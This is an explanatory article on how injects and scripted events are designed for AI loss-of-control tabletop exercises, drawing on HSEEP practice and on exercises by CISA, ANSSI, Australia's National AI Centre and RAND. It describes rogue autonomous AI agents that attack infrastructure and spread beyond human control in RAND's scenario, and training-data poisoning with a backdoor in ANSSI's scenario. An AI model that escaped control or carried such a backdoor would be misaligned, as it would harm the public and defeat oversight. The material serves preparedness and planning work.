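# Scenario injects and scripted events in AI loss-of-control exercises

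## What injects and starting conditions are

An AI loss-of-control exercise is a rehearsal for a crisis in which an AI system may be acting outside human control. The players take the roles of government officials, company leaders or, in some exercises, the AI systems themselves. A facilitator runs the session, describing a situation and asking the players what they would do. During the session, the players receive new information, such as a call from a data centre, a newspaper story or a demand from a foreign government. Emergency planners call each new piece of information or event an inject.

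Most of the vocabulary comes from emergency management. The standard reference in the United States is *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal manual for designing, running and evaluating exercises about any kind of hazard. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lists the 2020 revision as the latest. The manual separates exercises in which responders act in real time from those in which people only talk. In a tabletop exercise, which is the second type, players hear a scenario set at some simulated time and talk through the problems it raises. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews academic papers on tabletops about computer security and operations. The exercises it covers lasted from several hours to a few days and had 20 to 108 trainees.

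### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, gives the most widely backed definition of loss of control. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many different kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that insults a customer or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files doesn't meet this definition, because its owner can switch it off.

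According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that the capabilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, their report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Such judgements date quickly. The same report found that the length of task AI agents can carry out alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

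Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, adopts this definition in a framework for responding to loss-of-control incidents, but his paper *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition and that other response frameworks use broader ones. He also argues that people need a response plan if regaining control is "extremely costly", but that if it is impossible, the only useful work is done beforehand, to make the situation less likely. To leave players with decisions to make, an exercise about response therefore has to be set while regaining control is still possible, or earlier, while they are trying to find out whether they have lost it.

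### The parts of an exercise, with a power failure as the example

The terms are easier to see in a crisis that everyone understands. Suppose a county wants to rehearse a long power cut.

The organisers first set the starting conditions, which are the state of the world when play begins. In this exercise, it is a freezing January morning, and the county has one general hospital and an emergency contract with one fuel supplier. The players learn most of this in their briefing.

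The players do not learn all of the ground truth, which is what has really happened in the fictional world. In this exercise, the fuel gauge on the hospital's generator is stuck and shows enough fuel for six hours, but the tank holds enough for only four. HSEEP uses "ground truth" for the document that records such details, and makes one staff member responsible for keeping them consistent during play. This matters because a player might ask the hospital's engineer to check the tank by hand, and whoever is playing the engineer has to give the right answer.

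Then come the injects. The state of Massachusetts publishes a blank one-page *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* for writing them down. Filled in for the imaginary power cut, it might read like this:

| Field on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 7 |
| Event time | Expected 10:40; actual time left blank until delivery |
| Via (the channel) | Telephone |
| Who delivers (the sender) | A member of the exercise staff, playing the electricity company's control room |
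| Recipient player | The county's duty emergency manager |
| Objective | Find out whether the county can arrange emergency fuel within 30 minutes of a request |
| Event description | A fire at a substation has cut power to the east of the county, including the hospital |
| Inject (the text) | "We've lost the Eastfield substation. Don't expect power before midnight. The hospital says its generator has six hours of fuel." |
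| Expected action | The manager rings the fuel supplier, invokes the emergency contract and tells the hospital when to expect the tanker |
| Expected outcome | A tanker is on the road by 11:30 |
| Notes | If the manager has not rung the supplier by 11:10, release event 7A |

Much of the form is bookkeeping, but two of its boxes shape the exercise. The objective box records what the organisers want to learn from the phone call, so an inject that serves no objective leaves that box empty. The expected action box records the response the organisers think the inject should produce. Observers can assess the players against it, and filling it in commits the organisers to a view of what a good response looks like before anybody plays.

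Event 7A in the notes is a contingency inject, which the organisers hold in reserve and use only if play stalls or leaves the intended course. It could be a call from the hospital's director asking who is bringing the fuel. HSEEP's definition is narrower and covers only cases where a key player has missed an expected action. In that case, the call gives the player another chance to meet the objective.

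An inject's trigger is the condition that releases it. The trigger for event 7 is a time, 10:40, and the trigger for 7A is a missed action. A trigger can also be something a player does. For example, a manager who announces the power cut on local radio then receives many calls from residents with medical equipment at home.

The master scenario events list gives all the planned injects in chronological order, with the recipient, purpose and expected response for each. Each entry in the HSEEP format has ten items, similar to those on the Massachusetts form, and the players' expected actions are listed as separate events. Scenario time is the only trigger among the ten items, so the standard entry suits scheduled events, and a condition like the one attached to event 7A has to go in the notes.

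Not every tabletop needs such a list. The manual describes it mainly as a tool for exercises in which responders act in real time. For discussions, the template in HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020) divides the session into modules that each open with an update on the main events of the period, which amounts to delivering several injects at once. In computer security, though, a series of separate injects is the normal format. In the review by Vykopal and colleagues, eight papers described their format in enough detail, and seven of them used a series of injects that the participants did not know beforehand.

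Suppose the emergency manager never thinks about fuel and orders an evacuation of the hospital. The list has no entry for that. The facilitator can steer the manager back with event 7A, or accept the decision and work out what follows: how many ambulances the county has, which roads are icy, and where the patients go. Each answer creates the next problem. This is emergent play, in which events arise from the players' choices and their consequences, not from a script. HSEEP allows for it in what it calls games, where the designer may write the consequences of players' actions in advance or leave them to be decided during play. These games often proceed in turns, each representing a stated period in the fictional world. Different groups of players can start the same exercise from identical conditions and reach very different outcomes.

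The ground truth in an AI crisis includes facts that experts dispute, whereas in a power cut it is mostly a matter of engineering. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise. He recommends step-by-step escalation against an adversary that adapts, and automatic cut-offs for accidents, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. Until designers decide which kind of incident is under way, they cannot determine the right response or what the next inject should reveal.

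### Three reasons to hold an exercise

The same phone call about the substation can be a good inject or a poor one, depending on what the exercise is for.

Some exercises test an existing plan. A 2006 US law, passed after Hurricane Katrina, requires FEMA to run a national exercise programme that tests and evaluates the country's preparedness goal and related plans, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026). When a plan exists, the organisers can take the expected action from it. In a sample objective in HSEEP, the staff of a fictional city must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification, as the city's emergency plan requires. Event 7 suits this kind of exercise because the county has a fuel contract and wants to test whether staff remember to use it.

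Other exercises explore a problem that nobody yet knows how to handle. If the county had no fuel contract and no plan for a long winter power cut, the organisers could still fill in the expected-action box, but they would be guessing. They need events that force a hard choice and leave the answer open. Vykopal and colleagues summarise one paper which argues that current tabletop exercises fail to do this because they do not reflect uncertain, complex problems without obvious solutions. It proposes that participants bring their own unsolved problems and narrow them to a manageable size during the exercise, which the designer usually does during planning. The criticism clearly applies to loss of control, where established plans are scarce.

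Exercises can also teach, as tabletops do in university computer security courses. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) analyses exercises in which students do the work of an incident response team in a medium-sized or large organisation, practising communication and coordination alongside the technical response. The instructor already knows the answers and chooses events for the skills they exercise. According to Vykopal and colleagues, tabletops are designed to overwhelm trainees with information to imitate the stress of an emergency. An instructor teaching beginners might therefore send event 7 together with four less important messages, to see which one they deal with first. It is harder to establish whether the lesson has worked, as only three of the 14 papers in the review dealt with assessing participants.

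An exercise may serve more than one of these purposes, but its designer still has to know which matters most. An event with one correct response suits a test, but people learn very little from it when the aim is to explore a problem. Exploration works better with events that have no known answer, so it is unfair to mark anyone on them.

### Who runs them

Research institutes have done much of the public work on loss of control. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have both run exercises on it. Gruetzemacher's survey of proposed response frameworks includes RAND, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. He describes the field as nascent and dates most of its directly relevant work to the past year, so exercise designers who want to test an existing plan have only a few new ones to choose from.

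Governments have the most practice with the method, though mainly on other hazards. In a June 2026 Federal Register notice, FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would submit exercise reports, plans and requests for support under the HSEEP system, and would spend more than 14,000 hours a year doing so.

AI companies also rehearse, mostly in private. Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). According to the article, they expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. It might begin with a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's internal test environment,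 or with a person finding an unexpected use for models already on the market. Only the agent breakout would involve loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, and only if the agents proved very hard to stop.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of possible scenarios, but said it does not consider those scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, but many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planning Curi describes includes working through worst cases, but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before they have to legislate in a hurry. The companies treat the catastrophe as a starting condition and ask what politicians and the public do next, which requires quite different injects from an exercise about finding and stopping the AI system.

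Designers have three broad options for how much of a scenario to write before play begins. They can script the events and deliver them on schedule. They can fix only the starting conditions and let everything afterwards develop through play. Or they can prepare events but let a player's action, a missed action or a dice roll determine which ones happen.

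## The case for scripting events in advance

Emergency managers usually write the events before play begins because they want the exercise to serve particular objectives. HSEEP defines an exercise as an activity "to develop, assess, or validate plans, policies, procedures, and capabilities" that an organisation can use to achieve its objectives. If a county wants to know whether its staff can get fuel to a hospital, somebody in the exercise has to need fuel. Without a scripted event, the players might spend the whole morning on traffic lights and icy roads, and the county would learn nothing about its fuel contract. Planners guard against this with a master scenario events list, which, according to the manual, ensures that the events needed to meet all the objectives take place. Controllers, who deliver injects and manage play, also use the list to keep players within boundaries that the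 planners have set.

Cost is another reason to script events. A full-scale exercise can involve several agencies and real vehicles, and few counties could afford to repeat one if the important problem never came up. Scripting also helps with administration. When objectives refer to a common set of capabilities, an organisation can compare its results from year to year and meet the reporting conditions of its grants. FEMA's June 2026 Federal Register notice describes the wider preparedness system as allowing a "direct and defensible assessment of progress against clearly defined objectives". Such an assessment would be hard to make from exercises that took a different course each time.

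FEMA reviews the manual every six years, or as needed, so the 2020 edition is due for review in 2026. In the June notice, however, the agency proposed extending the programme's existing reporting forms, with comments open until 17 August.

### Building the list, step by step

Under HSEEP, planners settle an exercise's objectives first and begin on the evaluation criteria early, so that both can shape the scenario. The power cut from the previous section shows how this works.

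Planners begin by turning one or more of the senior leaders' priorities into objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, "show that the duty emergency manager can arrange emergency fuel for the hospital within 30 minutes of a request, using the county's contract" is a better objective than "test our fuel arrangements", which would fail most of these criteria. FEMA advises choosing a reasonable number of objectives, since each one needs its own events, observers and exercise time.

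They then link the objective to a capability, which is the means to carry out a function to a target level of performance under specified conditions. The objective applies to one January morning, but the county always wants the capability, which here is keeping essential buildings running without mains power. To make a capability measurable, the planners write a target that states a critical task, the size of the requirement and a time limit. The county's target might be to deliver generator fuel to one hospital within three hours of a power failure. The critical tasks can come from the organisation's own plans and procedures or from professional standards.

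The planners next write down the expected action, which is what an observer would see and hear if the county had this capability. Here, it would be the manager's call to the fuel supplier. This step often exposes a problem before the exercise starts. If the planners can't agree on who should make the call, the county's plan is unclear, and players could get it right only by luck.

The planners write the inject only at this point, working backwards from the action. The manager will not ring the supplier without knowing that the hospital is running on a generator with limited fuel, so a message has to include that fact. The message also needs a believable sender. In HSEEP, injects come from people and organisations that are not taking part, and staff in a room called the simulation cell make the calls on their behalf. If the hospital's own managers were playing, the planners would have to reconsider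 the inject, because those managers could report the fuel problem themselves or forget to. The county would learn something useful in either case, and a scripted call would prevent that.

Planners next decide when each inject will happen. FEMA wants the timeline to be as realistic as possible and based on expert advice. For example, a fuel supplier could tell the planners how long it takes to load a tanker. The injects must also follow a logical order, because one about a tanker stuck on an icy hill makes no sense unless somebody has ordered the tanker. Players will sometimes act earlier than the planners expected. If a cautious manager sees the weather forecast and rings the supplier at 10:20, the controllers should note the time and let play continue.

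Here is how part of the finished list might look in its short format, a spreadsheet with one row for each event:

| Event | Time | Type | From and to | Content | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10:40 | Inject | Electricity control room to duty manager | The substation is out of action and the hospital reports six hours of fuel | Arrange fuel |
| 8 | 11:00 | Expected action | Duty manager to fuel supplier | Invokes the contract and asks for a tanker | Arrange fuel |
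| 7A | 11:10 | Contingency inject | Hospital director to duty manager | Asks who is bringing the fuel | Arrange fuel |
| 9 | 11:20 | Inject | Radio reporter to press officer | Asks whether the hospital is closing | Correct a rumour |
| 10 | 11:35 | Expected action | Press officer to local media | Issues a statement agreed with the hospital | Correct a rumour |

Planners can read down the last column to check whether any objective has no events and whether events for one objective take up too much of the morning. A longer version of the list gives the exact words for callers to use. A staff member called the MSEL manager (after the list's initials) oversees the delivery of injects and tracks the players' expected actions.

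The final step is evaluation, which the planners have been preparing for since they wrote the objectives. Each evaluator has a guide that lists the capability targets and critical tasks to watch for. Afterwards, the evaluators reconstruct who did what, when, where and how, and compare this with what should have happened under the current plans. They leave the causes for a separate analysis. A manager who never called the supplier may not have known about the contract, or may have had an old telephone number. The county would fix the first problem with training and the second with a new contact list. These corrective actions go into an improvement plan, and the county is supposed to track each one until it is complete.

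All of this takes a lot of meetings. The manual describes five kinds, including one just for building the events list, although small exercises can combine or skip some. The people who write the list usually don't play, since they know what is coming. They should make no major changes to the exercise's design or scope at or after the final meeting.

The procedure leaves much about writing injects unexplained. In *Steps in writing an effective Master Scenario Events List*, Renger, Wakelee and colleagues (2009) describe the list as the blueprint of an exercise, yet they found little published advice on how to write one. The 2020 manual partly fills this gap with its event types, standard entry and agenda for the list meeting, but it offers much less help on how many injects an objective needs or how much each should reveal. Planners seem to learn these things through practice, and FEMA teaches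 the development and use of injects in a course for people with one to three years' experience planning and running exercises.

### Three scripted exercises about AI

Governments have already used prepared scenarios to rehearse AI incidents, but the three exercises below cover cyberattacks and organisational failures, not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

The earliest of them is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber agency, held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, working through a simulated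 cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

The incident developed in several stages, and each new stage served as an inject. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which covers this exercise and a later one, the organisers wanted to find out what companies and agencies could tell one another during such an incident, how companies would respond, and where both needed to improve their response plans.

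Several of these objectives begin with verbs such as "explore" and "examine", which fits a subject that did not yet have a joint plan to test. CISA then drafted a plan and tried it out in its next exercise with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. On 14 January 2025, CISA (2025) published the finished playbook, a set of voluntary processes for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. The emergency-management method assumes that a plan exists and is used to test whether people can carry it out. CISA's series suggests that when there is no plan, organizers can use a prepared incident to find out what one should contain, write it, and then test the draft with the people who would have to use it.

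ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, organised a larger exercise a month later with Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity centre that hosted the event. It took place on 11 February 2025, the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to ANSSI, nearly 250 people took part.

ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), the facilitators' briefing, warns on its slides that they must not be given to the players. It divides the scenario into three phases. First, attackers get into position in "concealed time". Opportunistic attackers then strike a fictional company, Novatrade Capital. Finally, a state-sponsored attacker targets the fictional Northgate National Airport. The scenario also includes an AI supplier. In the attack chain, the attacker gains initial access, moves across the victim's network and poisons the training data, which means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. The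 attacker can later trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the model, making the model's output unreliable.

The organisers decide in advance how each attack unfolds, and the injects show players signs of it. A script is most useful here because the clues have to agree with one another. The order of events can also mislead players. After dealing with opportunistic criminals, they may assume they have found the whole problem, while a more patient attacker is already in place.

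ANSSI (2025) built the exercise around 11 guiding questions to explore the particular difficulties of responding to attacks on AI systems, and did not use this script to grade anyone. In its annex, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, the agency treats the participants' discussion of those questions as the essential result. It also counted 57 press articles as a success because they raised awareness of the risks. An events list would not record that publicity, but it clearly had some value for an exercise held at an international summit.

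Australia's version is much smaller. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is a free kit that three to five colleagues, including a facilitator, can use to run an exercise in an hour. They choose from three scenarios, which the Centre wrote with some help from AI. In one, a customer-service chatbot starts giving customers misleading information. In another, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants. In the third, a grant application drafted with generative AI contains inaccurate claims and citations.

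Of the three exercises, this one has the strictest script. Facilitators may adapt the discussion to their organisation, but they must keep the core scenario unchanged and use the injects as written. Participants first see the scenario on the day. After a ten-minute briefing and ten minutes of discussion, the facilitator spends half an hour introducing scenario updates one at a time, each meant to add pressure and complexity.

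These updates test whether the organisation knows who is responsible for what. In the chatbot scenario, the team has to work out who is accountable for the tool's answers, how anyone would notice harm to customers, and what control the organisation has over a product it bought from a supplier. When a participant offers to check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The Centre tells facilitators to steer the group away from discussing how the AI works.

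Yet the guide has no expected actions in the HSEEP sense. The Centre describes the session as learning, not assessment, and does not want the group to look for a single correct outcome. The team should finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions that it could make progress on within a few months. The most likely reason for fixing the injects is that the facilitator may know very little. Anyone in the organisation can take the role, regardless of seniority or expertise, and a non-expert could not easily invent a plausible next development in a discrimination complaint, so the script provides one. This argument for scripting is separate from the one about testing objectives, and it may matter more for AI, where few organisations have an expert to spare.

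None of these scenarios requires an AI system that works against the people in charge of it. In Paris, human attackers corrupt a model, and in Australia, the owner of the misleading chatbot can take it offline. The exercises show that organisers can write workable injects about AI when a human attacker or a careless organisation causes the problem. A later section covers the harder case of an AI system that changes its behaviour in response to the players.

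### Whether exercises improve the real response

Emergency managers believe that rehearsal leads to a better response, but this is hard to test. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) explains that large public health emergencies are rare, so researchers have few chances to observe how well a response works, and health agencies use exercises as a substitute. The paper found that formal evaluation of performance in these exercises had been inconsistent, and that there was little research on how data from a simulated emergency support conclusions about real preparedness. Scores might improve from one exercise to the next only because participants are getting used to exercises.

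A more direct approach is to study people who rehearsed and later faced a real disaster. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, did this with healthcare staff who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, using an online survey followed by individual interviews. They did so because there was limited evidence about how exercises affect the response to real major incidents. The design suits an event that nobody could have scheduled, and it can show which parts of an exercise staff drew on that night. It is much weaker on what would have happened without the exercises, because it relies on people's memories of an extraordinary event and there was no similar incident to compare it with.

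The most encouraging results come from *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* (2014), a study of exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. It cites research linking regular participation in exercises with a better overall response to public health threats. Countries that had held joint exercises within their regions also reported that this had improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Such evidence from a real emergency is unusual, but the countries were judging themselves. Good organisation could also explain part of the link, because a well-organised health ministry is likely both to hold more exercises and to cope better with a pandemic.

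In the same study, however, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. The study links this to earlier research that questioned whether exercises adequately expose operational and logistical weaknesses. Finding gaps is one of the main reasons for testing a plan, and the emergency-management argument depends on it.

More recent work has not settled the question. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched four databases for work published between January 2013 and June 2024, along with reports from outside academic journals. They limited the search to countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich economies. Their review collects practices that can improve exercises, which is useful to someone who has already decided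 to hold one, but it does not test whether exercises work.

This evidence makes it plausible that exercises help, particularly by building relationships between people who will later have to work together, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. It also concerns exercises in general, so even a strong result would not show whether scripting caused the benefit. The case for scripting rests mainly on the argument that an objective may go untested if no event is planned to test it. That argument is sound, but it only shows that scripting helps an exercise cover its objectives, which doesn't ensure that participants will perform well in a disaster.

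### Whether rehearsed success breeds false confidence

Critics can argue that the method's main strength is also a weakness, because the planners take the critical tasks from the existing plan, write injects that call for those tasks, and then judge the players on whether they performed them. A team that does well has shown that it can handle the problems its planners thought of, but it may believe that it can handle a disaster. The county could pass its fuel test and still lose power at the hospital because of a faulty generator that nobody had thought to include. The planning team normally includes people from the participating organisations, which keeps the scenario realistic but also means that planners and players may overlook the same things. The low ratings for finding gaps are what we would expect if this problem were common, although they don't prove that anyone became overconfident.

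Emergency managers reasonably reply that a county without exercises is just as likely to be overconfident. It has a fuel contract on file and assumes the contract will work. An exercise at least tests that assumption, and HSEEP includes several measures intended to expose assumptions that are wrong. The scenario should be challenging as well as realistic. Facilitators remind tabletop players that the setting is no-fault, so people have less reason to hide mistakes. Evaluators record areas for improvement along with strengths, and later exercises in a series become more complex. On this view, a report with no corrective actions probably means that the exercise was too easy.

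The reply works for weaknesses inside the plan, such as the out-of-date telephone number. It is less convincing for dangers that the plan leaves out, because the evaluators' guides come from the same objectives and tasks as the injects. Outside experts on the planning team would help, as would asking evaluators to write down anything that surprised them, even if it is not in their guide. When reporting a success, the organisers can also limit their claims to what the exercise showed. They could report that the duty manager arranged fuel in 22 minutes, on a weekday morning, with the telephones working, but that result would not support a claim that the county is ready for a long power cut.

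## A scripted loss-of-control crisis in RAND's exercises

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents that no one controls attack vehicles, robots and power systems around the world. Event 7 of the power-cut exercise tested a fuel contract that the county already had, but no such arrangement exists for the crisis in RAND's scenario. The people who played it in 2025 believed the United States had neither thought through a response nor built the capabilities for one. RAND still fixed the events in advance, to find out what a plan would have to contain.

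### From nuclear weapons to AI agents

RAND calls the format "The Day After" and has used it since the early 1990s. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the name to a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes the first project, which RAND carried out for the US Air Force. More than 200 officials, military staff, congressional aides, analysts and journalists took part, in groups of six to 12 that acted as advisers to the president. Each group first met on "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear status quo, then on "the day after" somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Finally, the scenario moved back months or years to "the day before", and the group considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. Every meeting produced a memo to the president.

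The team had considered other methods. A review of the literature would have covered only the small part of the policy community that publishes. Interviews would have taken too long, and a questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more precise than the team could justify. The team also considered a two-sided game between players representing the United States and a new nuclear power. It decided against this because each game might take a different course, making the players' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from watching them.

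Millot and colleagues scripted events so that every group would face the same problem and they could compare the groups' answers, whereas emergency managers script events to test a particular objective. Because Millot's team had picked the participants deliberately, it claimed no statistical relevance for the results, only that it had found the main schools of thought in Washington.

RAND then applied the method to attacks on computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on a scenario about a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia, which RAND ran six times between January and June 1995. One of its conclusions was that the United States might not know when a network attack was under way, who was behind it or how they were carrying it out. Thirty years later, RAND built the first half of Robot Insurgency around the same difficulty.

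### Two hours and two turns

The AI version takes two hours with 10 to 16 people and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many audiences. In Robot Insurgency, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials that makes recommendations to the US president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

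In each turn, an expert briefs the players on events and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and consequences. The situation usually gets worse in turn 2. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it, which retains the old "day before" step.

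RAND normally sets these crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology and world politics have barely changed, except for changes described in the briefing. Because players already know this world, the briefing only has to cover the attack. Robot Insurgency is set even closer to the present, with a first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, at most about a year after the exercise was first run.

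RAND's exercises have no expected player actions. Notetakers listen for the issues central to the discussion, the capabilities players wish they had, and the response plans players think somebody should write. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. The notes are material for a plan that doesn't exist yet, whereas an evaluator in a HSEEP exercise checks players' actions against an existing plan.

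By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios in the series, according to Rich Girven of RAND, who described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Other scenarios include Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots, which is the subject of *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's use of the method in Europe.

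### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

In turn 1, the committee meets after a massive cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed twenty-six people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent further attacks.

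Turn 2 is set a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, that nobody controls them, and that they are spreading through digital systems everywhere and taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown. The players review their earlier recommendations and then advise the president again.

The researchers wanted to learn about both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control from a single scenario. They reasoned that the two are related because a rogue AI would have to act through computer systems, at least at first.

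The four groups were very different from one another:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
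| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts made up two-thirds of the players, but the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and the third was mostly junior analysts. So if all four groups raised the same problem, it was probably not peculiar to one profession, although four runs are few to generalise from. RAND's later exercise on an AI-designed virus had 119 participants in ten runs (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

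### Three suspects and three incompatible responses

The main finding is that players could not choose a response until they had decided who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to work with China very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

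A government can't easily do all of these. It would be very hard to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close technical cooperation. So if the United States guessed wrong about the culprit, it could lose the partner it most needed.

Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in ways to attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This list is probably the most useful result for anyone writing a real plan, because an official could act on it in the first hour of a crisis.

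All the groups also asked whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. They all wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control, but doubted that the government could do it. Players in the 1995 exercises had broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. One likely reason for the difference is that a hijacked vehicle or drone is itself a weapon, so switching it off removes a threat as well as a service.

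### Withholding the culprit, then naming it

Turn 2 opens with a single large inject. It arrives when turn 1 ends, whatever the players have done, and reveals part of the ground truth that the designers had withheld.

In the power-cut exercise, the emergency manager could ask somebody to check the fuel tank by hand and would get a true answer. But in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, players could not find out who had carried out the attack, whatever they asked, because the designers gave them no information about it. Every group is therefore equally uncertain for the whole turn and has to discuss how to act without knowing who was responsible.

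It also means we should be careful with the finding that attribution matters. The designers removed one fact and listed the uncertainty about it among the decisions for turn 1, so players could be expected to ask for it. The incompatibility between the responses is much better evidence, because it depends on how the players thought the United States should treat China in each case, and keeping the culprit's name out of the briefing does not determine that.

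The revelation in turn 2 that AI agents are to blame can turn the conflict between the two responses from a point of discussion into a consequence of the players' own advice. For example, a group that advised the president to send ships towards the Taiwan Strait learns a week later that AI agents are responsible, and now needs help from a government that is watching an American fleet approach. Smith and colleagues combine the results of both turns into common lists of issues and capabilities and do not record how far each group reversed itself, so it is hard to say how strongly the revelation affected the players.

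Players risk judging their earlier advice with hindsight. Advice can be sensible on the evidence available and still turn out badly, and a group that took precautions against China in turn 1 may have been right to do so. A good facilitator would ask what the players could have done better with what they knew at the time. Otherwise they may learn only that AI was the cause, and look for rogue agents in the next crisis, which might be the work of a hostile state.

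Designers who want to borrow the device could make the confirmation that players receive in turn 2 less certain. A real government might instead get an intelligence assessment with moderate confidence and a dissenting agency. An inject written in that form would make players reconsider their advice without ending the argument. Designers could also name a different culprit in different runs to see whether the no-regret measures still make sense in each case, though this would make turn 2 harder to compare across runs. Some variation will be necessary anyway, because the twist works only on people who don't know it, and RAND published it in October 2025. Players in an exercise on advanced AI are also likely to suspect an AI from the start.

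### What the players added

RAND's designers scripted the most frightening events in advance. The attack succeeds, the agents spread around the world within a week, and the AI doesn't communicate. Nothing a group recommends in turn 1 can change these events, so a group that advised isolating data centres on the first day faces the same agents in the same factories as a group that did nothing.

Many participants said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent because it had spread so far. That judgement is reasonable for the scenario, but it isn't evidence of whether a real AI system could spread like that or whether early action would stop it. In Gruetzemacher's terms, turn 2 lies close to the point where control is impossible to regain and only earlier preparation helps. Players understandably placed a lot of weight on building capabilities before a crisis.

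In a related complaint about the AI companies' planning for a catastrophe, Lawson says that news media treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. The same mistake would be easy to make with Robot Insurgency, where RAND chose the figure of 26 deaths.

The AI's silence had a similar effect. Players had to guess its goals and asked for research on the motivations and psychology of rogue AI agents so that someone could communicate with one. An AI that made demands or offered a truce would have raised other questions, such as whether to believe it.

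The players suggested setting up a back channel with China on rogue AI before any crisis, so that the two governments would already be familiar with the threat and could use the channel to coordinate. This is the clearest example of the players' own contribution, because the briefing about Los Angeles doesn't lead directly to the idea. It comes from thinking about how long diplomacy takes and how little time the scenario allows.

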